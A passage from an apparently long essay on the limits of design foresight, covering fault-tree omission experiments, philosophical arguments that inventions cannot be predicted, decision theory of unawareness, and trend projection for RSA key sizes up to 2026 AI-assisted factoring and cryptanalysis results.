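Terwiesch and colleagues tested no model newer than February 2025, and scores have been rising. They also compared models with 50 students who each contributed a few ideas. One designer working alone may well produce a narrower list than a model does.

### The car that will not start

Omissions are harder to see than resemblances, because anyone can compare a new design with an old one, but an omission leaves nothing to look at. Engineers often guard against omissions by drawing a fault tree, a diagram that divides the ways a system could fail into branches and then into smaller causes. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice when such a tree is missing branches.

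The experiment used an everyday failure, a car that will not start. The full fault tree had six main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. It also had a seventh branch for "all other problems". Participants had to imagine 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and estimate how many each branch accounted for. Some saw the full tree, and others saw one with three main branches removed. Participants read in the instructions that the categories probably did not cover every possibility, which was why the tree included "all other problems".

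In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) report that students who saw the full tree gave 19.5 percent to the starting system, 14.4 to ignition, 5.1 to mischief and 7.8 to "all other problems". Students who saw a tree without the first three branches gave "all other problems" 14.0 percent. If removing the branches had made no difference to their judgement, the missing shares would have moved into that category and brought it to 46.8 percent.

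| Who judged | Branches removed | Share "all other problems" should have received | Share it received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Car mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

People assigned the missing branches' share to the branches that remained. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26.4 to 43.2 percent. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start. An engineer who forgets a branch could therefore worry too much about the listed faults and too little about the overall chance of failure.

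The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the gaps as other people, but their results were better than that description implies. When the starting system, ignition and mischief were left out of the tree, the students moved about 16 percent of the missing share into "all other problems". The mechanics moved about 41 percent, which still left more than half unaccounted for. Only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the shortened one, so the difference between the groups may be partly chance.

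The "should" figures come from other participants' judgements, not repair records, so the study shows that people's estimates change with the list but not which estimates are right. The full tree, like the short ones, may have led people to underestimate the causes it left out. If it omitted a common cause of failure, the 7.8 percent for "all other problems" was also too low, and the study had no data that could have shown this.

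### Why the gap stays hidden

This result has several possible explanations, with different consequences for designers. People may not think of causes that the list omits. They may find the branches vague and put a faulty starter motor under "battery" because that seems close enough. Or they may trust the list, since they could sensibly assume that whoever drew up a chart of reasons a car won't start had included the important ones and left little for "other". In that case, their low estimate for "other" would be a fair reading of the evidence, not a failure of thought.

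Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested these explanations, which they called availability, ambiguity and credibility. They changed the cover story to make the tree more or less credible. They had people come up with causes of the fault themselves to isolate availability, and watched how people sorted causes into branches to assess ambiguity. They concluded that biased availability was a broad threat to estimates of likelihood, and that ambiguity made the bias worse in some cases.

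Ward's experiments also measured availability. People are likely to start a drawing from an animal that comes to mind easily, just as they put more of the blame on faults that come to mind easily. Slovic and colleagues quote a 1962 study by the geographer Robert Kates, who found that managers on flood plains treated recent floods as the upper limit of what they needed to worry about. Kates attributed this to people's inability to "conceptualize floods that have never occurred".

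But the people in the car study already knew about faulty ignitions. Every mechanic had seen one, and most students had probably heard of them. They just didn't think of the possibility. Designers make this mistake too, but they also miss possibilities they have never heard of, which is a more serious problem that the experiment did not measure. It seems unlikely that people allow more room for these than for possibilities they know about but forget. Whether anyone could give unknown possibilities a sensible probability is a separate question.

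### From the laboratory to the design office

Most participants in these experiments were students who worked alone for a few minutes on a task they did not care about, whereas professional designers have months, colleagues and a reputation to lose. Jansson and Smith's professional engineers also fixated, so training alone does not remove the effect. But the kind of training may matter. When other researchers repeated the experiment, mechanical engineers copied the example and industrial designers did not, perhaps because industrial designers learn to value products that look different.

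Evidence on teams is thinner. Howard, Maier and colleagues (2013), in *Overcoming Design Fixation Through Education and Creativity Methods*, gave Jansson and Smith's problems to 12 teams, but these were also made up of students. Teams have a clear advantage when their members start from different places. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues imagine a group that spends an hour discussing electric buses and other electric vehicles until an intern arrives late and asks about bicycles. A team loses this advantage if everyone hears the first suggestion or trained at the same firm.

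Companies also keep to familiar solutions on purpose. A firm may stay within its expertise because it can build those products well, and a designer may drop a promising idea because the project is already committed to another. Researchers sometimes call these choices fixation too, but they are decisions, and a creativity workshop will not change them. It is hard to tell from outside whether a designer copied a feature or chose it deliberately, which is one reason researchers have asked for more case studies of real projects.

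Omissions are easier to find in the record of professional work because some of them led to accidents. Slovic and colleagues collected several. The designers of the DC-10 airliner did not realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the cables for the five emergency cooling systems ran close together, so a single fire damaged all five. Builders of dams and levees did not foresee that people would feel safe and settle the flood plain. Floods then became rarer, but their average yearly cost rose.

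In each case skilled people had analysed the system and missed a path to failure. The levees are also an example of the envisioned world problem, since they changed the behaviour of the people they were meant to protect. But Slovic and colleagues chose these cases because something had gone wrong, and nobody has counted the omissions that a colleague caught in time. The cases show that professional teams can leave out whole branches, but they are little evidence of how often this happens.

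### Which instructions help

If people cannot help imagining what they already know, designers should plan around that limit, but if this is only a default, better instructions might change it. The limit is partly unavoidable, because any new idea has to come from something its author knows, whatever the instructions. It is easier to influence which knowledge people start from and how much of it they keep.

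Asking for originality does little. Ward's participants drew eyes and legs even when he asked for their wildest imagination, Marsh's students followed rules they had been told to avoid, and the language model told to be bolder added scents. These instructions describe the desired result but don't change the starting point. People who want to be original still start from the first animal they think of, such as a cat.

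Instructions that change how people work have done better. In *The Role of Imagination in Exemplar Generation*, participants saw a group of abstract shapes and invented another member. Those who had to explain their thinking before and during the task produced more imaginative shapes. Adding a shape that did not fit the group made no difference, although the researchers had expected it to help. The abstract shapes did not remind people of familiar animals or tools, so nobody yet knows whether explaining would work as well when people have a strong everyday example in mind.

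Design researchers have tried other techniques, such as building physical models, taking breaks, drawing analogies with distant fields and periodically reminding people to consider all their options. Terwiesch and colleagues note that showing people varied examples also tends to make their own ideas more novel, which is a reason to show designers several dissimilar solutions instead of one.

To avoid omissions, somebody has to name each possibility, but a designer does not need to analyze every one completely. Slovic and colleagues found that merely mentioning a branch, without listing the causes under it, let people estimate how much trouble they would find there when they saw it in detail. Dekker and Woods named one such possibility for free flight when they put a silent aircraft into the traffic. People who work with a system and people from outside the project are likely to name different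 things, and they will do so more freely if they write their lists before seeing the official one.

Naming possible faults can distort people's estimates. People assigned about 30 percent more of the blame to the same set of faults when the tree showed it as two branches instead of one, so adding branches also changes the estimates for everything else. A long list can make remote dangers seem likely, much as a detailed story can seem more likely than a bare one. Slovic and colleagues describe an engineer who tries to reassure an audience about burying nuclear waste in salt by going through each improbable way it might escape. The listeners may conclude only that more could go wrong than they had realised.

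## Whether future inventions and uses can be foreseen at all

Better instructions, varied examples and outside advice help designers think of more possibilities, but only ones that somebody could think of now. Some philosophers and economists argue that nobody, however imaginative or well informed, can foresee certain inventions and uses. If they are right, no technique for stimulating the imagination can remove this limit.

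### Popper's argument about future knowledge

The philosopher of science Karl Popper gave the best-known argument on this question in his 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. The book attacks "historicists", thinkers who believed they had found the law by which societies develop. *The Grounds for Anti-Historicism* (O'Hear, 2010) explains that they used this supposed law to justify large-scale political action. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) lists Plato, Hegel, Marx and Spengler among Popper's targets. Popper admitted that the book itself had shown only that historicism was a poor method. In the preface he offered a refutation that he thought rested on logic alone.

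He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of human knowledge strongly influences it and nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.

Popper supported the second premise with a short logical argument. If a chemist could work out today a theory that chemists will first reach next year, chemists would already have the theory, so it could not be next year's discovery. Popper applied this argument to any predictor, including a calculating machine or a whole society of scientists. A machine can compute its own future results only by producing them, and by then it is too late to predict them.

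In chapter 8 of After Virtue (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued that no one can predict an invention that consists of a radically new concept, because the prediction would have to contain the concept. He illustrated this with a story about two people in the Old Stone Age discussing the future. One predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and the other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes, a hub and an axle, then realises that he has just invented the wheel, so nobody will invent it in the future.

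### How far the argument reaches

How much Popper's first premise, that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, matters depends on what someone wants to predict. Popper accepted that economists could predict what would happen under stated conditions, and he ruled out predicting historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge influences them. The signal delay that astronauts on Mars will face does not depend on any future discovery, whereas the way people will use telephones in twenty years depends on many. The premise is also a generalisation about history, though a modest one, because logic cannot guarantee that anyone will discover anything next year.

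The second premise is easier to attack. In 1978 Peter Urbach, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, concluded that none of Popper's arguments against historicism was valid. The problem with this argument is the phrase "predict the growth of knowledge", which covers several different achievements.

People can often state a discovery long before they know that it is true. Physicists described the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012. Popper's argument allows such a conjecture, though it implies that nobody in 1964 could already have had the evidence found in 2012. Because some discoveries can be described in advance, MacIntyre confined his claim to radically new concepts.

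The argument also concerns what predictors can know about their own future results, so a better-informed outsider can sometimes predict other people's discoveries. A traveller who had seen carts elsewhere could have predicted that MacIntyre's Stone Age people would eventually have wheels. In a real case, people at PARC did not foresee the Web while Berners-Lee was building it.

Forecasters can also foresee that someone will solve a problem, or what a device will do, without knowing how it will be done. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that if an element released two neutrons for every one it absorbed, it could sustain a chain reaction and supply large amounts of energy. He did not know which element would do this, and nobody discovered nuclear fission, the mechanism he was missing, until 1938. Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in December 1942, nine years after Szilard's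 idea.

The same reply works against the story of the wheel. The Stone Age forecaster could have said that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads without having to think of a rim or a hub. But that forecast would not have told him how wide, firm or level to make a road for the new device. It would have been correct, but it would not have given him a characterised future. Foreseeing a function is enough for a designer whose decisions depend only on that function, but Popper's limit still applies when the decisions depend on details that nobody has worked out.

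### A screwdriver's uses

Felin, Kauffman and colleagues argue in *Economic Opportunity and Evolution* (2014) that nobody can list in advance every use of an ordinary object, even one that already exists. A screwdriver can drive a screw, wedge a door or open a tin of paint. Its owner can also tie it to a stick to spear fish, or rent out the spear for 5 percent of the catch. Felin and colleagues call the number of such uses "indefinite and unorderable" and conclude that no algorithm could list them all.

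Felin and colleagues think that a screwdriver's uses have no order like that of the whole numbers, and no rule for generating the next one. This is a stronger claim than saying there are very many uses. The whole numbers go on for ever, but a simple program can print them in order and will eventually reach any given number.

Felin and colleagues argue that businesses, unlike chess players, cannot work out every possible move. They were criticising a popular picture in management research, in which a firm searches a landscape of possible strategies for the highest peak and, like a chess player, has too many options to compare. They call their objection the frame problem, a term from artificial intelligence research that they use broadly to mean that nobody can list in advance every action and use that might matter in an open-ended situation. They add that without a list of possible outcomes,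 nobody can assign probabilities to them.

The argument began in biology. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, discuss the swim bladder, the gas-filled organ that keeps a fish from sinking or rising. They say it evolved from the lungs of early fish after water seeped in, leaving sacs that held both air and water. Once it existed, bacteria had a new place to live. No feature of the lung had evolved to control buoyancy or house bacteria.

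Kauffman tells a similar story, which may or may not be true, about tractors. Engineers mounted a massive engine on one chassis after another, and each chassis broke. Finally one of them saw that the engine block was rigid enough to hang everything else on. Companies also find new uses for their skills. Felin and colleagues mention Corning, whose glassmaking experience led it into fibre optics.

Taken literally, the claim about lists is doubtful. A program could print every possible paragraph of English in order of length, and any use that somebody can describe in English would eventually appear among the nonsense. This weakens the mathematical form of the claim but hardly helps a designer, who still has the hard task of recognising which paragraphs describe something that works and that people would want.

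A more practical reply is that designers can start from a need instead of an object. The tractor engineers needed something to hold the machine together, which narrowed their search to large, rigid things, so they did not have to list every use of an engine block. Felin and colleagues accept that people can list all the options in some narrow settings, and say that evolution explores a very large but limited set of directions. Later, in *Technology*, Felin and Singell ask how people arrive at useful combinations when the number of possible ones is astronomical.

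Starting from needs does not help predict uses that depend on things nobody has made yet. Felin and colleagues point out that a remote control makes sense only where there are televisions, programmes and people sitting down to watch them. Even a complete list of uses for an infrared lamp would have gone out of date once television spread. The argument about uses depends here on Popper's, because new inventions keep adding to what old objects can do.

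Felin and colleagues also claimed that people constantly solve the frame problem and computers do not. *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013) extends the claim that no algorithm can list all the uses of a screwdriver, arguing that no algorithm can, in general, find even one new use. This does not follow, because neither a person nor a program needs a full list of uses to find a new one, and people cannot list every use either. Language models now readily suggest new products, and the young Americans in Terwiesch and colleagues' study preferred GPT-4's ideas to the students'.

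### The designer fallacy

If nobody can list an object's uses, its designer cannot fix them either. Don Ihde, a philosopher of technology, used the term "designer fallacy" for the belief that designers can build purposes and uses into a technology. *The Designer Fallacy and Technological Imagination* (Ihde, 2008) models the term on the "intentional fallacy", literary critics' name for the mistake of treating an author's intentions as settling what a poem means. Users, materials and the surrounding culture also affect what a product becomes. Some of the earliest typewriters, for example, were aids for blind people.

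In 1878, soon after inventing the phonograph, Thomas Edison published a list of ten uses for it. He put dictation first and the reproduction of music fourth, although music later became the basis of the industry. Edison had thought of the most important use but underestimated it, whereas Weiser had not listed the phone's use as a status symbol at all. Better market research might have corrected Edison's ranking, but researchers cannot survey people about a use that nobody has listed.

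Ihde is right to warn against claims of complete control, though few designers would make them. Designers decide much of what people can do with a product by choosing its size, strength, price and safety limits, and a crash barrier, for example, is useful for little except stopping cars. The well-known examples are products whose uses changed, so a fair test would also include products such as kettles and crash barriers, which people still use as their makers intended. The fallacy is most tempting with a general-purpose device, whose physical form rules out very little.

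### When the list is incomplete

Standard models in decision theory, the study of how a rational person should choose, begin with a state space, a complete list of the ways the world might turn out. People in these models may not know which state is the true one, but Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, proved that such models cannot represent somebody who has failed to think of a possibility.

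One of their examples is a man who has a house built without foreseeing that city regulations will forbid the driveway where he wants it. (The economist Oliver Hart had made this mistake with his own house.) Dekel and colleagues place three conditions on his unawareness:

- If he is unaware of the regulations, he does not know about them, and does not know that he does not know.
- He can never know that he is unaware of these particular regulations, since he would then have thought of them.
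- If he is unaware of the regulations, he is also unaware of being unaware of them.

Standard models add the assumption that everyone knows whatever is true in every state. This seems harmless, but it contradicts the other three conditions. Let E stand for the regulations, U(E) for the states in which he is unaware of them, K for knowing, ¬ for "not" and Ω for the full set of states. Then

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω)

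The symbol ⊆ means that every state in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. If the man is unaware of the regulations, then by the third condition he is unaware of his own unawareness. By the first, he then does not know the statement "he does not know that he is unaware". But the second condition makes that statement true in every state, and under the standard assumption he knows everything that is true in every state. This is a contradiction, so U(E) must be empty, which means he is aware of everything in the model.

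The model still fails when its standard assumption is weakened. Dekel and colleagues required only that anyone who has thought of a possibility knows the obvious truths about it, such as "the regulations forbid it or they do not". Under this assumption, a person who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

They traced the problem to using the same states for both the theorist's description of the world and the man's. One remedy is to give the man simpler states of his own that leave out the regulations, so that the regulations are neither true nor false in them. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) builds a more general model of this kind for several people who are aware of different things. *On the state-space model of unawareness* (Rathke, 2023) instead keeps the standard model and revises the assumption about what everyone knows. Some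 philosophers reply that the theorem applies to only one of several notions of awareness. The theorem therefore limits one kind of model and does not show that reasoning about unawareness is impossible.

It still applies to ordinary design documents. A risk register whose probabilities add up to 100 percent is a state space, and it leaves no room for anything its writers missed. The second condition is also close to MacIntyre's point about the wheel. Nobody can write down the things they have not thought of, because writing one down means thinking of it. Dekel and colleagues distinguish this unawareness from ignorance. A doctor in the 1940s had not foreseen AIDS, but if someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she did not know. An outsider's question can therefore end unawareness even if the outsider has no answer.

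### What to do with the old probabilities

Once somebody points out a missing possibility, the designer has to fit it into the existing estimates. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) proposes a rule for doing so. In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, new information rules out some possibilities, and the probabilities of the rest rise in proportion until they add up to 100 percent. Under Karni and Vierø's rule, when people discover a new possibility, the probabilities of the old ones shrink in proportion to make room for it, so the ratios between them stay the same.

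Suppose a company designing a home camera estimates how likely a typical buyer is to use it mainly for each of several purposes. Then a tester mentions leaving it on to watch the dog, which nobody in the company had considered, and the team gives this use a probability of 20 percent. The probabilities of the original uses must now add up to 80 percent, so the team multiplies each by 0.8.

| Main use | Before | After |
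|---|---|---|
| Guarding against burglars | 60% | 48% |
| Watching a baby | 30% | 24% |
| Checking on an elderly relative | 10% | 8% |
| Watching a pet | not listed | 20% |

Burglars are still twice as likely as babies, and babies three times as likely as elderly relatives. If the team later rules out pets, ordinary Bayesian updating divides each remaining figure by 0.8 and restores the original numbers. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, trace the name "reverse Bayesianism" to this relationship.

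The rule is sensible if the team learns nothing from the discovery about the relative chances of the old uses. But if the people who want to watch pets would otherwise have bought the camera for security, all 20 points should come from burglars, leaving 40, 30 and 10. The ratio of burglars to babies would then drop from 2:1 to 4:3. As *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) explains, a person's beliefs after a discovery can reflect ordinary learning as well as wider awareness, and designers should account for the two separately.

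They should also ask who revealed the possibility. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) notes that in a strategic setting, another party may widen someone's awareness on purpose, so updating by the rule could conflict with what that party's incentives imply. For example, a supplier of pet products has a reason to tell the camera company about dogs rather than other possibilities.

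Experimental evidence is limited. Chakravarty and colleagues mention one experiment with results consistent with the rule, and a criticism that the rule makes no unique predictions about some observable choices. The fault tree experiment allows a rough comparison between two groups of students. The group with the full tree gave the battery 26.4 percent. Dividing the missing branches' probability proportionally among the remaining branches would raise that to 43.3 percent, and the group with the shortened tree gave it 43.2 percent, much as if the missing branches had been ruled out.

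The rule does not supply the 20 percent. Karni and Vierø regard this as no worse than ordinary Bayesian theory, which does not supply people's starting probabilities either. That defence is fair, but the missing number is often the one a designer most wants. Chakravarty and colleagues also assume that the outcomes of different actions are independent, which determines how the new probability spreads over combinations of outcomes. The decision maker must still provide the probability of the new outcome.

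### Planning for what nobody has named

People can also expect to be surprised. Karni and Vierø (2016) model decision makers who anticipate discovering things they cannot yet imagine, and who have beliefs about how likely such discoveries are and how good or bad they would be. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) extends the approach to someone who keeps sampling objects and may at any point find a new kind. A camera company could likewise keep a reserve for unlisted uses and decide whether it expects them to be harmful.

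Data can sometimes help to set the reserve. During the Second World War, Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a way to estimate the chance that the next item in a sample will be of a kind not seen before. They divided the number of kinds seen exactly once by the size of the sample. If 200 early owners name their main use for the camera, and 12 of them name a use that no one else names, the chance that the next owner will name a new use is about 12 in 200, or 6 percent. This qualifies Felin and colleagues' claim about probabilities, because the method needs no list of the missing uses. But it works only if later owners resemble the earlier ones, and a product that changes people's habits weakens that assumption.

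Some failures of foresight involve only things people already know. Karni and Vierø distinguish discovering a new action, a new consequence, and a new link between a known action and a known consequence. In their example of a link, from the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, and the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever but did not connect them.

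In Karni and Vierø's framework, a state assigns one consequence to each action, so two actions with two possible consequences make four states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number from four to nine, and discovering a third action raises it from four to eight. Discovering a new link between a known action and a known consequence adds no states, but it makes people take seriously some states they had treated as impossible. Designers can therefore look for missing links by checking every feature of a product against a list of known harms, including pairs that seem absurd. The number of pairs grows quickly, and they will not include harms that nobody has identified.

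The arguments rule out some things that clients and managers ask for. A designer cannot specify an interface to an invention nobody has conceived of, or certify that a list of uses is complete. Nobody can give a probability to a particular possibility before it has been named. Designers can still make claims about needs, physical limits and functions, although forecasters have an uneven record with such claims about technology.

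Designers can also limit an object's effects without listing its uses. Nobody could list everything a child might push into an electric socket. In many countries, sockets have shutters that open only when a plug's pins press on them in the right way. The shutters keep out hairpins and keys, as well as toys that did not exist when the socket was made.

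## What extending known trends can tell a designer

A socket with shutters stays safe because plugs and children change little over decades. Many products depend on conditions that do change, such as the price of memory or the speed of computers. Designers can sometimes use a projection to calculate these future conditions instead of imagining them.

Extending a trend works under three conditions. People must have measured the quantity for long enough to show a pattern, whatever drives the pattern must be likely to continue, and the design must depend on that quantity itself, not on something that used to rise with it. A projection can give the size of an improvement without specifying how anyone will achieve it, so Popper's argument about future knowledge does not rule it out.

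### Moore's law as a planning assumption

Few trends in technology have met these conditions as well as Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the number of components on a chip had roughly doubled every year, and projected 65,000 per chip by 1975. In 1975 he lowered the rate to one doubling every two years. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. Doubling every two years from there gives 2.4 billion by 2011, and one of Intel's largest server processors that year had about 2.6 billion.

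Chips improved steadily because smaller transistors cost less each, so sales of one generation helped to pay for the next. Software companies could plan around this. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, a team starting a three-year project can design for a machine four times as powerful as today's at the same price.

Until around 2004, smaller transistors also ran faster, so many programmers depended on an unchanged program speeding up on each new processor. Then heat stopped manufacturers from raising clock speeds much beyond 3 or 4 gigahertz. They kept adding transistors but used them for extra processor cores, which speed up a program only if programmers have divided its work between them. Extending the trend in transistor counts therefore still gave correct predictions, but extending the trend in the speed of unchanged programs did not, even though the two had risen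 together for decades.

### The 129-digit number

Cryptography is a harder case because its designers have to specify how strong a future attacker will be. A medical record may need to stay secret for 20 years, and an attacker can copy the encrypted version now and wait for better computers.

RSA, named after its inventors Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, is one of the most widely used encryption systems. Each user publishes a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who can factor the number, or find those two primes, can read the user's messages. Multiplying primes is much easier than factoring their product, so the designer's main decision is how long to make the number.

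In August 1977 Martin Gardner described RSA in his *Scientific American* column and printed a message that the inventors had encrypted with a 129-digit number. They offered $100 to anyone who could decrypt it. Gardner also reported Rivest's estimate that factoring a 125-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years. In 1994 about 600 volunteers working over the internet factored the 129-digit number in a matter of months.

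Faster computers account for little of this gap. *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (Lenstra and Verheul, 2001) puts the 1994 effort at no more than 5,000 "Mips years". A Mips year is the work that a VAX 11/780, a computer introduced in 1977, could do in a year. With the methods of 1994, a single 1977 computer would therefore have needed about 5,000 years in principle, one eight-trillionth of Rivest's estimate. The volunteers finished in months because they used many faster machines.

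The famous estimate went wrong mainly because it assumed a slow method, although some better ones were already known. The inventors' technical paper, published in February 1978, gave a formula for the running time of a faster method by the mathematician Richard Schroeppel. For 129 digits, that formula gives roughly 19,000 years at a million steps a second, within about a factor of four of the computation used in 1994. The paper recommended numbers of 200 digits, and nobody announced factoring an RSA number that long until 2005.

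### A key size for each year

Arjen Lenstra, who had helped lead the 1994 effort, and Eric Verheul wanted to replace such one-off estimates with explicit assumptions that users could change. They offered lower bounds that would be safe if current trends continued, and wrote that they did "not aim to predict the future".

Their starting point is a level of security that people had already accepted. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the American government introduced in 1977, takes about 500,000 Mips years to break by trying keys. Each user chooses the last year in which they would have trusted DES, and Lenstra and Verheul's default is 1982. They then assume that computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months and that attackers' budgets double every ten years. The effort that should be out of reach in year *y* is

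500,000 × 2^((*y* − 1982)/1.5) × 2^((*y* − 1982)/10) Mips years

Suppose a company in 2000 needs to protect data until 2020, which is 38 years after 1982. Computing power doubles 25.3 times in that period, a factor of about 42 million, and budgets double 3.8 times, a factor of about 14. The result is 2.94 × 10¹⁴ Mips years.

Attackers in 2020 will also have better methods. Lenstra and Verheul estimated that over the previous 25 years new algorithms had helped people factor numbers about as much as new hardware had. They listed 15 developments since the early 1970s, each with a substantial effect. Separate improvements by many people can add up to steady progress even though nobody can predict any one of them. Lenstra and Verheul therefore assumed that new algorithms would also halve the work every 18 months.

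In 1999 researchers had factored a 512-bit number, which has 155 decimal digits, with less than 10,000 Mips years of work. From 1999 to 2020 there are 14 halvings, a factor of 16,384. The new key must therefore be harder to factor than the 512-bit number by a factor of

(2.94 × 10¹⁴ × 16,384) / 10,000 ≈ 4.8 × 10¹⁴

A standard formula for the running time of the number field sieve, the fastest published factoring method, converts this factor into a length of 1,881 bits. Without the allowance for new algorithms, the same calculation gives about 1,380 bits. The other 500 or so bits protect against algorithms not yet invented, which the company does not need to predict.

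Lenstra and Verheul checked their rate by starting from the factorings of 1988 and 1994 instead of 1999, and the recommended sizes barely changed. This is good evidence that the rate held from 1988 to 1999, but 11 years is a short record for a table that runs to 2050.

The method works less well for elliptic curve cryptography, a rival system that uses much shorter keys. Researchers had made almost no progress against well-chosen curves, so there was no rate to extend, and progress might come as one sudden discovery that broke the system. For 2020, Lenstra and Verheul suggested 161-bit keys for someone confident that no progress would occur and 188-bit keys for someone more careful.

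Agencies choose different margins even for RSA. According to Giry's *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* (2020), the American standards institute NIST and the French agency ANSSI accept 2,048 bits until 2030, while the German agency BSI recommends 3,000 bits for 2023 to 2026. Lenstra and Verheul's table gives 2,493 bits for 2030.

A projection also helps only if people act on it. Lenstra and Verheul estimated that 512-bit RSA keys had stopped being adequate after 1986. *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…* (McPherrin, 2026) describes factoring, for fun, a 512-bit key that belonged to a company that vouched for the identity of websites. The Netscape browser still included that key in March 1999, and Netscape removed it in 2002.

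### Records on the trend and discoveries off it

The public factoring record stood at 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026, when two new results broke it. Eric Lu announced the factors of an 862-bit number on 3 September (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). On 19 September Stephen Weis, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, factored an 896-bit number with the company's AI model Claude (Weis, 2026, *RSA-896*). AI agents had adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors, and Weis used machines that would otherwise have been idle (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*).

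Two factoring records in 16 days probably do not mark a break in the trend. By the running-time formula, an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work to factor as an 829-bit one. At Lenstra and Verheul's rate, six and a half years of progress in hardware alone would provide about 20 times as much computing for the same money. Under their full assumptions, which include better algorithms, the budget of the 1999 effort should have been enough by 2026 to factor a number of about 1,420 bits. Publicly known factoring has advanced much more slowly than they allowed for, so companies that followed the table had a wide margin. Lenstra and Verheul would not have counted on that margin, since they thought it safe to assume that unpublished work was many years ahead.

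The calculation also depends on their stated assumption that breaking RSA is as hard as factoring, which nobody has proved. In the same month, researchers described a way to forge RSA signatures without factoring and with far less computing, as Slashdot's *There's a New Way to Break RSA Encryption* (2026) summarises. In November, AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, made attacks on old 1,024-bit keys even cheaper. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure.

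Growth in computing power played no part in the attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist the quantum computers that could one day break RSA. A digital signature is a way to prove who sent a message. HAWK had survived two years of expert review in a NIST competition for new standards. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a serious weakness in about 60 hours, working with a researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. Breaking the smallest version of HAWK was expected to take about 2⁶⁴ steps, and the new method needs about 2³⁸.

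That is a 67-million-fold reduction, or 26 halvings. At Lenstra and Verheul's rate, new algorithms would have taken 39 years to achieve it. HAWK's designers could have restored its strength by doubling the key size, but short keys were much of its appeal. They withdrew it at the end of July (Wetmore, 2026, *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*). Nobody was using HAWK, so the discovery did no damage, and the competition exists to find such flaws early. An earlier attack had broken another candidate, SIKE, in an hour on a laptop.

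On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced a more serious discovery. While testing unreleased AI models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and are not an immediate threat to the public, and they have withheld the details. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and who advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. Both companies now plan to move their systems to newer standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

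Lenstra and Verheul warned in 2001 that "a single bright idea" could make any popular system much weaker than expected. Until the details are public, outsiders cannot tell whether longer RSA keys would help or whether the key-size tables are still useful.

Designers can also overreact to a new algorithm. In November Anthropic shared a method by which a quantum computer could attack some of the mathematical problems behind the newer standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the computation this method needs grows more slowly with key size than it does for earlier attacks. At the key sizes people use, however, the method needs vastly more computation than those attacks, which are already far out of practical reach. A designer needs to know both the growth rate and the computation needed at present. CIRG expects improvements to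 the method but still recommends moving to the newer standards, at the highest security level each application can support and with schemes that can be replaced quickly.

### How long-range technology forecasts have fared

Choosing a key length is unusual because it depends on a few measured quantities. Most decisions about future products depend on which technologies will exist, and forecasters have a mixed record of predicting that.

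In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered "very likely" by 2000. The list included home computers that would communicate with the outside world and artificial moons that would light large areas at night. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel of technologists and futurists score the list. The panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts to be good and timely. About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with fewer than half in every other field.

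Albright attributes this to sustained trends in computing. Capabilities kept rising while costs kept falling, so more people could afford to experiment, and their work kept the trends going. He advised forecasters to look for other technologies with this pattern. His explanation fits the key-length case, but one field out of nine is a small sample, and Albright identified the pattern after he knew which field had done well.

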